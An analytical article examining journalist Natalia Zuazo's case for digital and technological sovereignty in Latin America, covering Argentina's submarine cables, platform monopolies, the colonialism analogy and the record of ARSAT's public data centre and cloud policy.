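# Natalia Zuazo's argument for digital and technological sovereignty in Latin America

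## Who Natalia Zuazo is and how she came to the question of sovereignty

Natalia Zuazo is an Argentine journalist and political scientist who writes about the politics of technology. In two books and in interviews, she has argued that Latin American states rely too heavily on a few foreign companies for networks, data storage and digital services, and that they should build and govern more of these themselves. This position is usually called technological or digital sovereignty, though Zuazo often argues for it without using the word "sovereignty", speaking instead of "politicising technology" or of alternatives that the state ought to create.

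Natalia Zuazo is a journalist. *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, a booklet by Linares, Pulleiro and colleagues that includes their June 2020 interview with her, introduces her as a political science graduate of the University of Buenos Aires and the director of Salto, an agency for communication, innovation and digital analytics. Salto's stated aim is to politicise technology to bring about social change. In her first book, *Guerras de internet* ("Internet wars", 2015), she tried to stop readers from taking the workings of the network for granted. In her second, *Los dueños de internet* ("The owners of the internet", 2018), she explained how a handful of companies came to dominate it. She is neither an engineer nor a public official, which matters when assessing her claims about what the state is technically able to do.

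### Three kinds of sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is the capacity of a state or community to choose, build, maintain and govern the technology it depends on. In *La soberanía tecnológica como camino hacia la independencia digital de Costa Rica*, Araya Urbina, Lacayo Picado and Solano Salazar define it similarly and add that its purpose is to avoid dependence on infrastructure and services controlled by foreign corporations or global powers.

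Digital sovereignty is a broader claim to authority over the data, networks and platforms within a territory or community, and over the rules that govern them. A platform is a company that connects groups of users, sets the rules of their exchange and collects the data it produces. Scholars disagree on how to define digital sovereignty, and Suárez-Gonzalo (2023) treats the term as disputed. Most of the authors she surveys worry about governments' poor response to the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed, and about the power of the United States and China to impose their norms on everyone else.

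Data sovereignty is narrower than either. It means control over where data sit, who may use them and under which law.

Suppose that a ministry in Buenos Aires keeps its files with an American cloud company, on servers in Virginia. An American court can order the company to hand them over, and the ministry may never hear of it. A better contract could solve much of this data sovereignty problem by requiring the company to move the files to a data centre in Argentina and giving the ministry sole control of the encryption keys. The ministry would then control its data but still lack technological sovereignty, because no public employee could run the storage if the company doubled its price or withdrew the service. Digital sovereignty concerns whether Argentina can make every company in its market submit to audits, report leaks and pay fines, whoever stores the ministry's files. A state can have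 strict rules without owning any servers, or own a data centre but have hardly any rules about what its officials do with the contents.

### The cables at Las Toninas

*Guerras de internet* starts with the physical network, in particular Las Toninas, a small seaside town in the province of Buenos Aires where submarine fibre-optic cables come ashore. According to La Voz de San Justo's *De Las Toninas salen los cables submarinos que dan Internet al país*, the town is Argentina's main internet access point, though not its only one, and users soon notice when a cable fails. An undated report in El Cronista, from before Google and Meta arrived, describes the landing station of the American carrier Level 3. The cable runs beneath the town's streets and comes up in a room about as wide as a toilet cubicle, next to a shelf of repair tools.

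Starting with cables suited Zuazo's purpose because a cable plainly has an owner, a route and a permit, while a reader who pictures the internet as a cloud has little reason to ask who owns it.

In 2015 Zuazo also took up the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that carriers, the companies that move the data, should treat all traffic alike and neither slow one service down nor sell another faster delivery. Carriers wanted to be free to manage and price traffic on networks they had paid for. Content companies defended neutrality by appealing to freedom and equality, and they also had a commercial interest in not paying the carriers extra. The two camps are much less distinct now than they were then, because some content companies have gone into the cable business.

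421's *Who Controls the Las Toninas Submarine Cables and Your Internet Access*, an account that takes in events up to 2025, lists seven submarine cables connecting Argentina:

| Cable | Year | Owners or builders |
|---|---|---|
| Unisur | 1995 | Antel (Uruguay), Telxius |
| South American Crossing (SAC) | 2000 | Cirion Technologies, Sparkle |
| South America-1 (SAm-1) | 2001 | Telxius |
| Bicentenario | 2011 | Antel, Telecom Argentina |
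| Tannat | 2018 | Antel, Google |
| Malbec | 2021 | V.tal, Meta |
| Firmina | 2025 | Google |

The list needs a few corrections. Its 2018 date for Tannat's Argentine landing is too early, because the cable at first connected Brazil to Uruguay and Google (2019) announced the extension to Las Toninas only in June 2019. As Baladron and Rivero (2022) point out in *Los cables de la Red, en unas pocas manos*, Malbec is a regional cable that runs 2,600 kilometres to Rio de Janeiro and Praia Grande in Brazil and does not cross an ocean. An older report in El Cronista also includes Atlantis-2, a consortium's cable to Europe via Africa, which is missing from both 421's list and Baladron and Rivero's list of November 2022.

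Telecommunications companies laid the first four cables, and Google or Meta was involved in each of the last three. The Argentine state does not appear in the table. The only public owner listed is Antel, the state telecommunications company of Uruguay, which has less than a tenth of Argentina's population. Antel has a share in three of the seven cables. Ownership also changes over time. In one El Cronista report, the South American Crossing belonged to Level 3. In the other, it belonged partly to CenturyLink, and it now belongs partly to Cirion.

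421 suggests that saying Google and Meta control the cables is "not necessarily clickbait". The claim exaggerates their share of the cables, since four of the seven have nothing to do with either company, but it is much closer to the truth when measured by capacity. Google designed Firmina to carry 15.03 terabits per second on each pair of fibres, nearly eight times the 1.92 terabits that the whole SAm-1 cable carried at the time of El Cronista's report. SAm-1 may have been upgraded since. The same shift is visible across the continent. *Informational Sovereignty at Risk* (2026), using figures from the research firm TeleGeography, attributes half of the new international bandwidth installed between 2020 and 2024 to content platforms such as Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. These platforms also use half of the bandwidth between the United States and Latin America.

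The market on land may also be becoming more concentrated. In February 2025 Grupo Clarín, which controls Telecom Argentina, bought nearly all of Telefónica's Argentine mobile business for $1.245 billion. The merged company would hold almost 70% of services, and the government had not yet approved the purchase when 421 reported on it.

A new submarine cable adds capacity and gives traffic another way round a fault. Argentina's regulator, ENACOM, saw only the benefit when it authorised the Firmina cable in August 2022, citing the country's growing demand for international capacity. Baladron and Rivero worry that a new cable can also be a source of dependence, first because of geography. Most of South America's internet traffic travels through the United States, and in 2022 only four of the world's 450 or so submarine cables crossed the Atlantic from south to south. A country's courts and intelligence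 services can reach traffic that passes through it, and Latin American presidents were among the targets of the American surveillance that Snowden revealed.

Google decided to build Firmina, a cable that runs some 13,500 kilometres from South Carolina to Las Toninas, with branches to Uruguay and Brazil. Its Argentine subsidiary hired an American firm, SubCom, to deliver the system ready for use, and SubCom hired the consultancy WSP to obtain the permits. By then the route and design were settled, and the Argentine state was largely left to grant or refuse permission. A company that pays for a cable also tends to put its own services first. In the project it filed with ENACOM, Google named Google Cloud, Gmail and Google Meet among the services that would become more reliable.

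In 2012 the South American bloc UNASUR announced plans for an optical ring to link the region's national fibre networks, and for new submarine cables to Africa and Europe. Nobody built the ring, and no government had revived the plan when Baladron and Rivero wrote ten years later.

This does not mean that one company could cut off Argentina's internet. Data can take many routes, and as 421 explains, a request generally needs a submarine cable only when its two ends are on different continents. Officials at the ministry would therefore depend on a cable to open files stored in Virginia, but the cables at Las Toninas would hardly matter if the files were in Córdoba. Where a state stores its data partly determines how much it should worry about who owns the cables, and Zuazo eventually turned to the subject of storage.

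### From citizens to companies to the state

In 2015 Zuazo was mainly concerned with the rights of citizens on a network that belongs to others. The network's cables had led her to ask who owned it. By 2018 her concern had shifted to economic concentration, and she was asking how so few owners had come to hold so much of what people do online. *De la utopía al monopolio*, the first chapter of *Los dueños de internet*, begins by telling readers that half the people in the world are at that moment connected to the services of at least one member of what she calls the Club of Five: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Amazon. One of the chapter's epigraphs, from the writer Ben Tarnoff, defines neoliberalism as the idea that everything should be run like a business.

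Zuazo brought the state into her argument at about the same time. In an interview that the Buenos Aires magazine *Revista Ñ* published on 30 July 2018, Tripodi (2018) asked her what users could do to protect their data. She began with rights, as she might have done in 2015, saying that users are customers too, and above all citizens, and can demand proper treatment of their data. But she said that while a shopper who dislikes a piece of clothing can buy another brand, digital platforms offer no such variety, so the state has to generate alternatives. She used the word sovereignty here about Barcelona, which she credited with "options of technological sovereignty". In Argentina, she said, the state merely acted as a mentor to technology ventures, helping a few successful ideas and leaving the rest to competition. She would have preferred it to work with free hardware and software, which others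 can study, copy and reuse, so that an innovation might benefit all of society.

This general demand had become a specific complaint about administration by June 2020, when Linares and colleagues interviewed her during Argentina's coronavirus quarantine. They asked whether the country had made progress in protecting sensitive public data. She replied that the opposite had happened under Cambiemos, the coalition that governed from 2015 to 2019, when officials bought storage abroad as a first step without even checking whether the capacity existed at home. She had no doubt that it did, and pointed to ARSAT, the state telecommunications company. She thought the country lacked a decision to use that capacity and officials who trusted the public administration to do the job.

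Zuazo's complaint is again about the ministry's files, but it goes beyond what the interviewers asked. They asked about data protection, which a foreign supplier with a good contract might have provided. She objected that nobody had looked at what the state could do for itself, which is a point about technological sovereignty, whether or not she uses that term. She gave no figures for ARSAT's capacity or costs in the interview, so her confidence about either needs separate support.

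She made a similar point about Conectar Igualdad, the national programme that gave laptops to school pupils. She called it a titanic task, and thought it had worked best once the social security agency took over logistics and left teaching to the education ministry. The state later let the programme lapse. Such a programme takes years to build, and its absence may go unnoticed until an emergency. During the quarantine, schools had to hand out printed booklets to children who would not have needed them if they had had working computers at home.

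Zuazo kept her earlier concerns as she took up new ones. In the same conversation she recalled that the head of the Buenos Aires city government had won election after promising 10,000 facial recognition cameras, and that only a few people in civil society organisations seemed to mind. She expected the pandemic to start new arguments over how far states may use technology to watch their citizens. She therefore wanted to strengthen the state's capacity while also protecting citizens from its power.

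She also mentioned artificial intelligence, which she said she preferred to call "increasingly automated decisions". She was referring to the sorting of users' content and the processing of city data that Google sells to governments under the label of smart cities. The June 2020 interview is the latest dated statement in this sequence. It took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of what Zuazo thinks about the AI systems of 2026.

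## Why Zuazo thinks dependence on a few companies is a political problem

Zuazo explains why she wants the state to create alternatives to the big platforms mostly in *Los dueños de internet*. She argues that platforms tend towards monopoly because of how their costs and user networks work, and that a monopoly over everyday activities such as searching, paying or reading the news gives a few owners power over people who cannot vote them out. In her view, this concentration of power results partly from what governments fund, buy and leave unregulated, so governments could change it. She borrows this last point from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who holds that inequality results from policies and strategies rather than from inexorable economic laws.

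Zuazo examines Microsoft in schools, Google and personal data, Facebook and the news, and Uber and urban transport. Uber does not belong to the Club of Five, and Apple and Amazon, which do, have no chapter of their own, so the Club is best read as shorthand for a kind of company. She also counts a Latin American company, Argentina's MercadoLibre, among the platforms. Its payment system, MercadoPago, which passengers use to top up the SUBE card for public transport, is one of her examples of a service people can hardly avoid.

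### How one company comes to dominate an industry

Zuazo takes from Alex Moazed and Nicholas Johnson's book *Modern Monopolies* the idea that platforms have a marginal cost near zero, meaning they spend almost nothing to serve one more customer. A hotel chain such as Hyatt can sell rooms online, but it has to build more rooms to sell more of them, while Airbnb only needs someone to post another listing.

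The largest company has an advantage because it can spread the cost of building a service over more users. If a service costs F to build and c to run for each of its N users, the average cost per user is F/N + c. If F is $100 million and c is ten cents, the average falls from $100.10 with a million users to $1.10 with a hundred million. A newcomer with few users cannot match the larger company's price unless someone covers its losses.

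Low marginal cost alone does not produce a monopoly. A newspaper's website also costs very little per extra reader, and there are thousands of newspapers. Zuazo supplies the missing element when she says that software has become a cheap commodity and that a platform's value lies in its network of users and the data they leave behind. Travellers look where most hosts advertise, which draws in more hosts. Companies such as Amazon and MercadoLibre then add their own payment systems, which give buyers and sellers another reason to stay, until one or two platforms have the whole industry.

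Zuazo contrasts platforms with older monopolies such as Standard Oil, which had to invest in wells and machines and so owned means of production, whereas platforms own the "means of connection". The economist Cédric Durand uses a similar term, "means of coordination", in an interview in Nueva Sociedad's *La hipótesis tecnofeudal* (2025). He includes data centres, cables and technical skills, and he counts states among those who depend on them. His term fits Zuazo's later complaint about ministries that buy storage abroad better than her own term does, because hers was mainly about users.

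Her claim that platforms' dominance does not come from what they physically own was already too strong in 2018. In the book's third chapter, *Google y el monopolio de los datos* (2018), she herself describes the server farms Google built to store copies of the web, and the laptops and phones it later sold. Google has since laid the Firmina cable. Serving one more user still costs little, but a competitor now has to match the cables and data centres as well as attract users. This undermines the contrast with Standard Oil but makes her conclusion about dominance more plausible.

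### How large and how concentrated

Zuazo illustrates concentration with several figures, some more reliable than others. She says that hundreds of thousands of sites accounted for half of internet traffic in 2007, and that by 2014 thirty-five companies did. She also says that Google and Facebook take 85 of every 100 dollars invested in the internet. This looks like a misreading of a 2016 estimate by Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, about each new dollar spent on online advertising. The two companies' share of all online advertising in the United States was closer to three-fifths.

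Zuazo writes that in 2016 the combined revenues of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple exceeded the gross domestic product of 88 per cent of the world's countries, or 176 out of 196. But 176 out of 196 is about 90 per cent. The percentage seems right and the count wrong. The companies' accounts for 2016 show combined sales of about $470 billion, and roughly two dozen economies were larger than that, including Argentina's at about $557 billion. That leaves about 88 per cent of the 196 countries with smaller economies. The count may come from a list of 200 economies, since 176 is exactly 88 per cent of 200.

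A worse problem is that the comparison sets revenue against GDP. Revenue measures sales, while GDP measures the value producers add to the goods and services they buy. If Amazon buys a kettle for $18 and sells it for $20, its revenue is $20 but its value added is at most $2. Measured by value added, the four companies would overtake far fewer countries. Zuazo could have made her point more safely by comparing the companies' revenue with governments' revenue, since both are money an organisation takes in. Governments collect only part of GDP, so the four companies would have overtaken even more of them.

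The same four companies have grown a great deal since, with sales of about $1.7 trillion in 2025, well over twice Argentina's GDP. There is also evidence of market concentration. The consultancy Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. In August 2024, a US federal judge found that Google handled about 90 per cent of general searches in the United States and had unlawfully maintained its monopoly.

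A leading platform can still lose its place. Zuazo recalls that AltaVista, Yahoo and MySpace were all popular before they declined, and a large network of users did not save MySpace. Low costs and networks explain why an industry tends to have one winner at a time, but she turns to money and beliefs to explain why the present winners are so hard to displace.

### Finance, techno-optimism and the entrepreneur

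Zuazo names three forces that sustain what she calls technological neo-imperialism. One is economic: platforms rely on finance capital and deepen inequality as they grow. Uber, for example, has to pay a driver for every trip, so it lacks the near-zero costs of a search engine, and investors covered its losses while it expanded. Zuazo also sees a contradiction in admirers of free markets who distrust central planning by states but seem untroubled when a company plans a whole sector with its algorithms. Talking to Tripodi in 2018, she named tax avoidance as the main problem with many technology companies, because it leaves the state with less to spend.

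The cultural force is techno-optimism, the belief that a country should always adopt more technology and measure any harm afterwards. Zuazo traces it to the 1990s, when US Vice-President Al Gore promoted the "information superhighway", and also finds it in the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that the main technological trends are inevitable. She gives technology part of the credit for the five-year rise in world life expectancy between 2000 and 2015. In her June 2020 interview with Linares and colleagues, she said that more technology would be very positive in Argentine provinces such as Formosa and Chaco, where she put internet penetration at 30 per cent. But before installing a system, she argues, a government should ask which personal data the system needs, where to store them and how to protect them.

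The political force is the belief that the state should leave decisions about the technological future to talented entrepreneurs. In Argentina, Mauricio Macri, the Cambiemos president, campaigned for "a nation of 40 million entrepreneurs". Entrepreneurs have kept their appeal since his government ended. *Profetas del algoritmo en acción* (Busón Buesa, 2026) describes Elon Musk as a moral reference point whose techno-utopian stories shape the collective imagination.

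Zuazo answers by citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *The Entrepreneurial State* (*El Estado emprendedor* in Spanish) traces the technologies inside the iPhone to public money. The state funded the internet, GPS, the touchscreen and the voice assistant Siri, often when private investors would not take the risk. On this view, a state can correct market failures and also create new markets, provided it accepts that some of its investments will fail.

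Mazzucato's example is good evidence that states can innovate, but weaker evidence for Zuazo's conclusion about Latin America. The state in the example is the United States, which has an enormous military budget and universities to spend it in, and it mostly funded research that companies later turned into products. Argentina has much less money, and running a reliable storage service for ministries takes different skills from funding research into touchscreens. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, whom Zuazo cites elsewhere in the chapter, has since provided a more relevant example from Latin America. In an interview published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2023), he presented the computing project of Salvador Allende's government in Chile as an attempt to combine efficiency, innovation and popular participation. The project shows that a poorer state could attempt such a thing, but the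 coup of 1973 cut it short, so it provides little evidence of how it would have worked over twenty years.

### A responsibility that governments share

Zuazo does not blame the large technology companies for everything. In her view, the Club of Five is doing what companies do when it makes money and answers to investors. She cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks Silicon Valley's executives are practising capitalism as they learned it in business school, and that they too are stuck in a race in which a company must grow or die.

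Zuazo draws on Morozov, who thinks the public sector can no longer imagine solutions other than corporations, markets and networks, but cannot abandon its duties either, so it recruits companies to perform them. The government expects speed and savings, while the company gets assured profits and access to users' data, which may be worth more in the long run. Other governments praise Silicon Valley and take no initiative, and Zuazo holds them partly responsible for the resulting inequality.

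Zuazo is perhaps too generous to the companies here. A few pages earlier, she describes platforms lobbying governments and journalists and moving earnings through tax havens, and the pursuit of profit does not require a company to do either. But her main point does not depend on excusing them. If incentives drive a company's behavior, replacing its executives will change little, and the remedy has to come from whoever can change the incentives.

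Zuazo's best illustration of what a government gives away is a case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which she retells in *Google y el monopolio de los datos* and which involves none of the five companies. The public school system in Washington, D.C. had the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research build IMPACT, a tool for ranking teachers and dismissing those at the bottom. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' results in language and mathematics, with no allowance for poverty or family circumstances. In a class of 25 or 30, three pupils with bad results could get a teacher dismissed. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whom the principal and the parents praised, got a very low score in 2011 and joined about two hundred others on the list for dismissal. Nobody could tell her how the formula worked when she demanded to know.

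The city and its contractor were both American. Keeping the data in a public data centre would not have helped Wysocki, because the problem was that officials acted on a score they did not understand. The case therefore supports Zuazo's demand to politicise technology more directly than her argument for technological sovereignty. Both ideas involve technical skill, since a school system with staff who could read and change the formula could at least have answered her.

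It also helps explain why Zuazo would later prefer the phrase "increasingly automated decisions" to "artificial intelligence". Someone makes a decision and someone lives with it, and the word "intelligence" tends to hide both people. Her phrase describes IMPACT well, but it is less suited to a system that writes text or computer programs.

In her 2018 book, Zuazo wrote that advances in data science, microprocessors and machine learning had brought the world into the era of artificial intelligence. She was concerned with who supplied the data. By 2017, she wrote, the old warning that "you are the product" had become "you are the data that train the machines". She predicted that many services would stop being free once companies had finished this training, unless societies changed the economics of data extraction. In 2026, search, email and the main social networks still cost users no money,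 although companies now sell subscriptions to their most capable AI models.

### The comparison with empire

Zuazo thinks the Club of Five dominates the world much as the colonial powers did when they partitioned Africa and Asia, and she calls the result a new colonialism. Between 1876 and 1915, about half a dozen countries took a quarter of the world. Western powers held 35 per cent of the earth's land in 1800 and 80 per cent in 1914.

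Zuazo compares the large platform companies to the imperial powers, which also had a lead in technology and needed customers beyond their borders. British merchants wondered what would happen if each of China's 300 million people bought a box of nails. Mark Zuckerberg asked much the same about people without internet access when he launched internet.org, which offered poor countries a free but limited connection that included Facebook. Both also claimed to bring improvement. Leopold II of Belgium spoke in 1876 of bringing civilisation to Africa, and platform companies speak of democratising commerce.

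Zuazo acknowledges important differences between the companies and the empires. The companies rose without violence, and they collect data rather than territory and gold. They increasingly cooperate, while the empires fought over their gains. The Club of Five also rules with almost complete consent (as she puts it, there is nobody in the world who does not dream of an iPhone), whereas the empires never persuaded most of their subjects to live as Europeans did.

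Zuazo oversimplifies some of the history when she says that the colonial powers left no independent state outside Europe and the Americas. Ethiopia and Siam, among others, stayed independent. Her own country, Argentina, offers a much closer precedent for a ministry's reliance on a foreign cloud company than the conquest of the Congo does, because both forms of dependence rest on contracts. Argentina was independent in the late nineteenth century, but British companies owned most of its railways, with the agreement of its governments, until the state bought them in 1948.

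The comparison also leaves it unclear who the imperial power is. Zuazo places it in Silicon Valley, and Colomina (2026) describes a handful of technology giants that rival states in geopolitical influence. The political scientist Ian Bremmer has called this situation a "technopolar moment". But the companies are also subject to American law, and an American court could order the release of files belonging to the ministry in Buenos Aires. By 2020 Zuazo was also including Chinese companies, particularly Huawei, in her account.

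In 2021, the Brazilian journal *EPTIC* interviewed Zuazo for an issue on the geopolitics of communications. *Geopolítica de las comunicaciones* (Fernández, Terán and colleagues, 2021) says the conversation again dealt with world power, this time with how it is being reordered. According to *Apresentação da Revista* (Martins and Bolaño, 2021), the issue's interviews with Zuazo and the British media scholar Graham Murdock also covered platform work, the environmental crisis and surveillance. Murdock's objection to labels such as platform capitalism, technological imperialism and data colonialism bears on Zuazo's vocabulary. He thinks each label describes one part of the present economy but misses how the parts interact, as well as the contradictions of capitalism itself. Zuazo can explain the companies' conduct without such a label, since she says they are doing what capitalism requires of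 them.

### Whether consent weakens the comparison

Consent does seem to weaken the comparison with colonialism. Colonial rule was a crime above all because it was imposed by force, and nobody forces a person to open a Gmail account. *The Economist* has argued that big technology companies do not control their users, however much they might like to. Users also seem unlike colonial subjects because they get a valuable service for free. UNAM's *Is Google an evil genius?*, a summary of the *Economist* article, cites a National Bureau of Economic Research paper that values search engines at more than a thousand dollars a month to each user.

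The researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines. A high answer shows that search is very useful, but also that going without it would be very hard, which makes the estimate less reassuring. People would also ask a lot to give up running water, which is one reason states regulate water companies.

Zuazo's own reply is the comparison with clothes shopping that she made to Tripodi, in which platform users, unlike shoppers, have no other brand to turn to. This is a strong argument for social networks because, as Sally Burch and Osvaldo León point out in an essay in the booklet edited by Tricontinental, people have to be where their friends, relatives and customers already are. They add that a city may find it almost impossible to leave a supplier of "smart city" services, because it would lose all the data and knowledge built up over the years. The argument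 is weaker for search, since other search engines exist and anyone can switch in a minute. Even there, the ability to switch matters less than it might, because Google has paid to be the default search engine. The American judge who ruled against the company in 2024 found that it had spent more than $26 billion on this in a single year, mostly in payments to phone makers and browser companies.

Zuazo has not quite settled whether people use the dominant platforms by choice. In *Los dueños de internet* she writes that platforms dominate because users choose them, and shortly afterwards that people are almost obliged to use them and so accept their terms. Both can be true of the same person, who may have chosen WhatsApp freely in 2012 but could not leave it now without losing touch with relatives. Her argument requires the second claim, which supports a charge of dependence more readily than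 one of colonialism.

Her examples also include people who never consented to the systems that affect them. A job applicant rejected by a CV filter has not accepted any terms of service from the company that made it. Wysocki did not sign up for IMPACT. If a ministry stores a citizen's tax records in Virginia, the citizen cannot take them to another ministry.

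## What Zuazo wants states to do, and how such policies have fared

Zuazo has made her proposals piecemeal, mostly in interviews. In July 2018 she called for free or at least replicable software and hardware. She also praised Barcelona, speaking to Tripodi, for making public contractors share the data they collect. In June 2020 she told Linares and colleagues how public bodies could use domestic data storage before buying it abroad. She also asked for joint regulation of platforms, ordinary taxes on them and subsidies for local culture. The storage proposal is the most detailed and the easiest to check, since Argentina had already built much of what it requires.

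### A public body in need of storage

In 2020 ARSAT answered to the government's Secretariat of Innovation. Zuazo wanted the secretariat to offer the company's capacity to public bodies and make sure they knew about it. Each body would then need staff to guide it in processing or storing its data. She accepted that this might cost more at first, but expected it to be cheaper in the long run.

Argentina did have the capacity. The state created ARSAT in 2006 to keep the country's satellite positions, and the company opened its data centre in December 2012. The centre meets the Tier III standard, which allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year, according to Agencia TSS's *La nube pública de ARSAT* (2021). The same article claims that ARSAT's new cloud service could meet the needs of 90 per cent of public bodies. Those bodies may hold a smaller share of the state's data, because the tax and social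 security agencies hold far more than many minor offices.

Some Cambiemos officials knew about this capacity, so Zuazo's complaint that they never checked it is too simple. *Políticas para la infraestructura de telecomunicaciones en la Argentina* (Califano, 2025) cites a former ARSAT official who said the Ministry of Modernisation had bought the data centre's entire capacity and given it away. The government went back to selling the service before it left office, but by then many public bodies owed ARSAT money. The same ministry also announced a storage agreement with Amazon. Telling these officials about ARSAT's capacity again would therefore have changed little. Califano's interviewees include people who served the next government and had reason to blame the previous one, though the unpaid debts also appear in an official report.

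States find it harder to supply staff than servers. Hugo Scolnik, a manager at ARSAT, told Agencia TSS that public bodies had an enormous shortage of computer security staff and that many could not pay enough to keep them. A computer scientist interviewed by Califano thought the data centre's hardware was sound but its software development methods were twenty years behind. A ministry that rents from Amazon pays partly for Amazon's engineers, whereas under Zuazo's plan the state would have to find and keep its own.

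### Whether public storage is cheaper

No published comparison supports Zuazo's claim that storage at ARSAT would cost less in the long run, though one would be fairly simple to make. If a ministry spends M to move its files and then pays ARSAT an annual fee of a instead of a foreign company's fee of b, it recovers its money after M/(b − a) years. If the move costs $2 million and the fees are $600,000 and $1 million, that takes five years. If ARSAT charges as much as the foreign company, the ministry never recovers the money. For the state as a whole, this calculation works only if ARSAT's fee also covers the new servers it needs every few years. If the fee is too low to cover them, or ministries don't pay it, the Treasury bears the cost.

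In its slides for customers, ARSAT (2023) promotes its service largely by offering payment in pesos, along with protection under national law. Paying in pesos matters because Argentina often runs short of dollars, but it does not make the service cheap, and the servers are imported.

Ezequiel McGovern, the engineer who designed the data centre's infrastructure, comes closest to defending Zuazo on cost. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 21*, he describes ARSAT as profitable and its costs as competitive. He estimates that Argentina spends $60–80 million a year on satellite communications and that about $60 million of it goes to ARSAT instead of going abroad. This is an insider's estimate, and it covers satellites, not data storage. His example of VMware, whose software divides one physical server into many virtual ones, is more relevant. The company changed hands and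 raised its prices so steeply that many smaller European firms had to switch. A ministry that can leave its supplier has some insurance against such price rises, which is worth paying for even if public storage is never the cheapest.

Some evidence from private business suggests that owning servers can save money. The American software company 37signals said it had cut its yearly cloud bill from $3.2 million to $1.3 million by 2024, after buying about $700,000 worth of servers. But it had steady traffic and already employed skilled staff, which many Argentine ministries lack. Zuazo's claim is plausible for large, stable systems such as archives of case files, but doubtful for a small office that would have to hire someone to run its servers.

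### The Conectar plan

Three months after Zuazo's interview, the government of Alberto Fernández presented Conectar, a plan for 2020–2023 that put new money into ARSAT. One of its aims, according to the Argentine government's *Informe final consulta pública nube híbrida en gobierno* (2021), was to enable ARSAT's data centre to sell cloud services efficiently to public bodies. A government policy document came close to what Zuazo had asked for by giving priority to ARSAT's services within a "hybrid cloud", a mixture of public and private storage.

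Califano's figures allow a comparison of the plan's aims with its results:

| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic network | 4,000 km of new fibre | 928 km newly in service by May 2023 |
| ARSAT-SG1 satellite | Ready in 2023 | 42% complete at the end of 2023, after $130 million |
| Health centres online by satellite | 1,697 | 1,287 |
| Villages and towns online by satellite | 370 | 170 |
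| Hybrid cloud | A model for combining ARSAT with private companies | Public consultation in 2021, no agreement |

The pandemic and the war in Ukraine delayed parts for the satellite, and a former official admitted that the launch date had been too optimistic from the start. For the data centre, the government bought new equipment and opened a portal where public bodies could order computing and storage themselves. It also discussed letting Amazon build a data centre in Argentina or rent space in ARSAT's, but neither happened. Califano concludes that the government never settled on a comprehensive strategy for data sovereignty. Conectar invested in storage, but the government did not fully make the decision that Zuazo had said mattered more than investment.

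ARSAT's fibre network has done better. It had 8,090 kilometres in service in 2015, more than 30,000 by the end of Macri's term and 32,804 in 2023, and McGovern now puts it at 35,000. Most of the growth came under Macri, whose government Zuazo criticises, although the previous government had dug nearly all the trenches. The network probably survived changes of government because it had paying customers. It sells capacity wholesale to more than a thousand internet providers, many of them small firms and cooperatives, and ARSAT says in a presentation that the network brings in 57 per cent of its income. The data centre depended more on public bodies, some of which did not pay.

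According to the same presentation, the network halved the price of internet access. ARSAT does not explain the figure. It froze its wholesale prices through high inflation until late 2023, so a subsidy may account for part of any fall in price.

### ARSAT since December 2023

Javier Milei became president in December 2023 and within weeks sent Congress a bill that would have allowed the government to privatise ARSAT. The law that Congress passed in 2024 left ARSAT off the list of companies that could be privatised, but in July 2026 Perfil's *El Gobierno infla recursos en Aysa, Enarsa y Arsat* (2026) described it as in the process of being sold, while the flow of public money to it was speeding up. That spending is weak evidence that the government has changed its mind about privatisation, because a government may well spend on a company to make it easier to sell.

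ARSAT has continued to operate in the meantime. According to Convergencia (2025), it signed agreements with twelve software firms in September 2025 to sell additional services. The government halted a planned trans-Pacific fibre-optic link with Chile, McGovern says, and an earlier change of government had diverted a $200 million World Bank loan meant for a second data centre. In November 2026, TeleSemana's *Argentina* (2026) reported that the company's future was still under debate.

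Public ownership has its own risks. Buenos Aires Times' *Prosecutor seeks questioning of 10 in ARSAT graft probe* (2026) reports that a federal prosecutor is investigating alleged bribery and fraud in contracts that ARSAT awarded between 2020 and 2024. The allegations cover the years of the Conectar plan, and no court has ruled on them. According to Califano's sources, ARSAT also had no approved accounts for the four years before the plan. Zuazo asks for officials who trust the public administration, and they would have more reason to if ARSAT published audited accounts on time.

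### Where the state's data are now

Nobody outside the government can say exactly where Argentina keeps its public data. In *El circuito del dato público*, Perpetuo (2026) traced where several state platforms are hosted. The systems for electronic case files, online paperwork and digital signatures use ARSAT's data centre. Mi Argentina, the app that holds citizens' identity documents and draws on tax, health and social security records, has no publicly disclosed server location. Some of this evidence dates from 2017–2021, so the arrangements may have changed.

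The government's coronavirus app, CUIDAR, is the most awkward case for Zuazo. The Fernández government launched it in April 2020, two months before she complained about the previous government. Officials of the Secretariat of Innovation, the office she expected to promote ARSAT, told a civil rights group that the app's data were on Amazon's servers. The app's terms of use did not mention Amazon or any transfer of data abroad.

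The United States was not on Argentina's list of countries with adequate data protection, so transferring personal data there required contractual safeguards. Perpetuo could not find these safeguards in Amazon's guide to Argentine privacy law. In a trade framework announced in November 2025, Argentina promised to recognise US data protection as adequate, which would remove the requirement.

La Política Online's *Milei le entrega a Amazon y Google las bases de datos* (2026) is more careful than its headline, which accuses the president of handing the state's databases to Amazon and Google. In it, Mariano Goñi, technology secretary of a small-business association, says that public bodies have bought foreign cloud services since 2017, under three presidents, and that there is no proof that the central tax, identity or social security databases are entirely abroad. He thinks ARSAT could host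 much of what the state runs, with the largest systems moving gradually. Much as Zuazo did six years earlier, he sees the lack of a binding policy on which data must stay under state control as a bigger problem than a lack of capacity.

In the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de resolución*, Deputy Maximiliano Ferraro turned these complaints into questions for the government. He wants a list of every foreign cloud contract since December 2023, and he asks where the data is stored, how much capacity ARSAT has, how much of it is used, and why the government didn't give ARSAT priority. He also asks who holds the encryption keys, which may matter more than where the data is stored, because the American CLOUD Act lets the authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever their servers are. The list of contracts would at least show how often officials had followed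 Zuazo's first step.

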